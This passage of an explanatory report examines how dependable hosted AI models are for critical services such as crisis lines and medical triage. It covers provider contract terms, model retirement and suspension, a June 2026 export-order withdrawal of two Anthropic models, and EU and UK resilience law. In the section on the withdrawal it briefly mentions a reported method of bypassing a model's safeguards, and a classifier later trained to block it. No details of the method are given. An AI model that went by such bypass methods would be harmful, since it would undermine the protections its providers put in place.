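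Google Cloud's general terms have long prohibited "high risk activities", which they define as uses where a failure could be expected to cause death, injury or damage. Their examples include air traffic control and life support. Anthropic makes customers responsible for judging whether an answer suits their purpose, including whether a person should review it, and disclaims any warranty of fitness for a particular purpose.

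Human review can also help during an outage, because the people who review the model's decisions are already there and may be able to take over. But it does little for a product that gives no sign when it fails. In the care home example, the home would seem to comply with OpenAI's policy if a nurse reviewed every fall alert the model sent, even though the nurse would have nothing to review when an outage stopped the alerts.

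A customer who ignores these restrictions also risks losing the service, because Anthropic and OpenAI may both suspend customers who violate their policies. If a company builds an unsupervised medical system on a hosted model, a suspension could therefore take that system down.

### Retirement and suspension

A provider can also end access on purpose, most predictably by retiring an old model, which has the effect of a permanent outage with advance notice. Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and Amazon's has been to give at least six months on Bedrock. Sixty days may be enough for a writing tool, but it is short for a medical product whose developer has to repeat all its safety tests on the replacement, and it doesn't help if nobody updates the device that uses the model.

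Providers may change a service without retiring it. Under the 2025 version of its agreement, OpenAI had to notify customers if an update materially reduced what the service could do. A customer then had five business days to decide whether to leave, with 30 days' written notice. That is probably too little time to find out how a replacement model behaves.

Anthropic may end its standard contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, or immediately if it believes the law prohibits the service. It may suspend access for several other reasons:

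- an attack on the service, or a risk of one
- a violation of its policies by the customer or any of the customer's users
- a legal change that bans the service or makes it much more expensive to provide
- a supplier's decision to cut Anthropic off

The second reason could be a problem for a public service such as a crisis chat, which cannot choose who writes to it. One user's attempt to get dangerous instructions might put the whole account at risk. Anthropic promises only reasonable efforts to give written notice and accepts no liability for the consequences. OpenAI's agreement also allows suspension without warning where necessary. OpenAI promises to try to keep a suspension narrow if the reason is a security emergency, and to help restore access once the customer has fixed the problem.

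Neither company describes a faster appeal for services that protect people. A charity could ask for a named contact and a warning period when it signs the contract, but it has little bargaining power, so a second provider that it has already tested is more dependable protection.

### The withdrawal of 12 June 2026

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government export control order barring foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order applied to foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees.

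Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that evening. UC Today's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* explains that the company had no reliable way to check the nationality of its API users at that scale. Fortune (2026) reported that the other Claude models, including Opus 4.8, kept working.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The order arrives and Anthropic disables both models |
| 27 June | The government has partly lifted the ban and controls which companies get access |
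| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic begins to restore access |

The table combines information from Anthropic's statement, Ruwitch and Simon's *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (2026), and Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

The government had apparently learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method revealed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. Either way, customers could not have predicted the date from a status page.

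Anthropic announced the withdrawal on the day it happened, without advance notice, and could not tell customers when the models would return. A developer who had built a product on Fable 5 had to move it to another model over a weekend.

The standard contracts did not offer a remedy either. Anthropic accepts no liability for a suspension that the law requires, at least under the terms it was using in November. The cloud companies' SLAs would not have helped. Microsoft excludes downtime caused by "government action", and Google Cloud and AWS exclude anything outside their reasonable control. AWS also counts only requests to models that are available on Bedrock, so requests to a withdrawn model may not count in the uptime calculation. Without these exclusions, 18 days of downtime in a 30-day month would mean 40% uptime, far below the level at which AWS credits the entire bill.

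Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), citing Forbes, reported that Anthropic was offering partial refunds to people who had upgraded to certain paid Claude plans between 9 and 14 June, if they cancelled by 20 June. Businesses that used the API pay for what they use, so they would not have paid for answers they didn't receive, but they bore the cost of switching. A large customer with a negotiated contract might have had better terms.

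The withdrawal also shows a limit of a common backup plan, buying the same model through two companies. Anthropic expected access through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft to return after its own services, according to UC Today, so a product with this backup would have lost both sources. Opus 4.8 or another company's model was a workable substitute for many tasks. But even a second American company was not fully independent of the government. Ruwitch and Simon reported that OpenAI had agreed to let the administration screen users of its new model. An open-weight model on the customer's own computers would have kept running.

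Fable 5 behaved differently when it came back. Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier that blocked the reported bypass in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. A security product that had passed its tests on Fable 5 in early June could therefore have got some of its answers from a weaker model in July.

*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that establish users' nationality. Such controls might let a company keep serving some people under a similar order, but they would be hard to justify in a crisis chat, where asking for a passport would drive people away. Anthropic, Fortune and UC Today do not mention any injuries in their reports on the withdrawal.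 The models had been on sale for only a few days, so few critical services could have depended on them.

### What the law requires

The relevant laws in the EU and the UK require companies that use hosted models to prepare for failure. No general rule in either place sets a minimum uptime for those models.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this but does not require them. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes the triage of emergency patients and safety components in critical infrastructure. A warehouse robot's planning software or a general health chatbot might fall outside the list, depending on what it does and whether product safety law covers it.

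The duty falls on whoever puts the complete system on the market, which the Act calls the "provider". This is usually the developer of the downstream product. So if the medical advice service sorted emergency patients, its developer would have to plan for outages at the model company. A hospital using the system would have to follow its instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and stop using it if it became dangerous. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have separate duties for general-purpose models, including documentation for downstream developers, but none of these duties requires a particular level of availability.

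Article 15 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. For now, a developer who ignores outages is unlikely to break this article, although laws on medical devices or product liability may apply.

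Banks, insurers and other financial companies in the EU already have stricter duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025. They must have continuity plans and, for any outside technology that supports a critical or important function, a plan for leaving the supplier. Their contracts for such functions must set precise performance targets and notice periods. A European bank could hardly meet these requirements with a "best-effort" service, so it would have to negotiate better terms or keep the model out of critical work.

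DORA also lets European regulators directly oversee technology suppliers that they designate as critical. The first list, from November 2025, had 19 companies. It included the European arms of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, which all sell hosted models, but they were designated as suppliers of technology to the financial sector in general. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list. A bank that used Claude through AWS would therefore have been getting it from a designated company, while a bank that bought it directly from Anthropic would not.

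The UK has a similar regime for "critical third parties". The Treasury designates the companies, and financial regulators then check that those companies test their resilience and report major incidents. The rules took effect on 1 January 2025. A year later the Treasury had not designated any, and a parliamentary committee urged it to designate the main AI and cloud suppliers by the end of 2026.

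These regimes protect the stability of the financial system. Neither helps a crisis line or a care home, which can suffer just as badly from an outage. Designation also would not have prevented the June withdrawal, because a regulator in Europe cannot overrule an American export order.

### Whether providers should promise more

Buyers have a good case for stronger guarantees. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) called the Claude API's availability that spring below what large companies usually expect, and warned that poor reliability could slow the use of AI in critical work. Redress Compliance's *The SLA Gap in Enterprise AI Contracts* argues that companies accept terms for AI that they would refuse for other business software. It describes a financial firm that had no SLA when an API outage lasted four hours. The consultancy then negotiated one for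 the firm. Redress Compliance earns money from such negotiations, but its example shows that at least one provider was willing to agree to better terms.

A larger penalty would also give providers a stronger reason to prevent outages. A provider that is down for three hours loses at most a tenth of the month's fees, and only from customers who file a claim, while customers bear most of the losses from the outage.

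The counterargument is that reliability takes spare computers, and AI chips are scarce and expensive. In the earlier queue example, reducing the load from 80% to 50% of capacity cut the average delay from 0.5 to 0.2 seconds, but serving the same traffic at the lower load requires 60% more computers. Providers would have to pass that cost on or accept fewer customers. The recent changes at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google fit this explanation, since all three offer weaker commitments for some of their newer or more limited models. However, none gives scarcity as the reason in its terms.

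Guarantees can also shift harm from one customer to another. A small charity's crisis chat is already among the first services to lose out when providers give priority to customers who pay more. It could become even less reliable if a bank gets a better contract.

For safety, whether urgent requests get through matters more than the size of the credit. The medical service has only 15 urgent messages an hour. Even if three arrived in the same minute, they would use 12,000 tokens, about a quarter of the smallest amount of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI sells on Scale Tier. Providers could offer much smaller reservations for this kind of traffic without using much hardware, perhaps after checking that the customer runs a critical service. The customer would still need a fallback in case the data centre fails or a government orders the model off the market.
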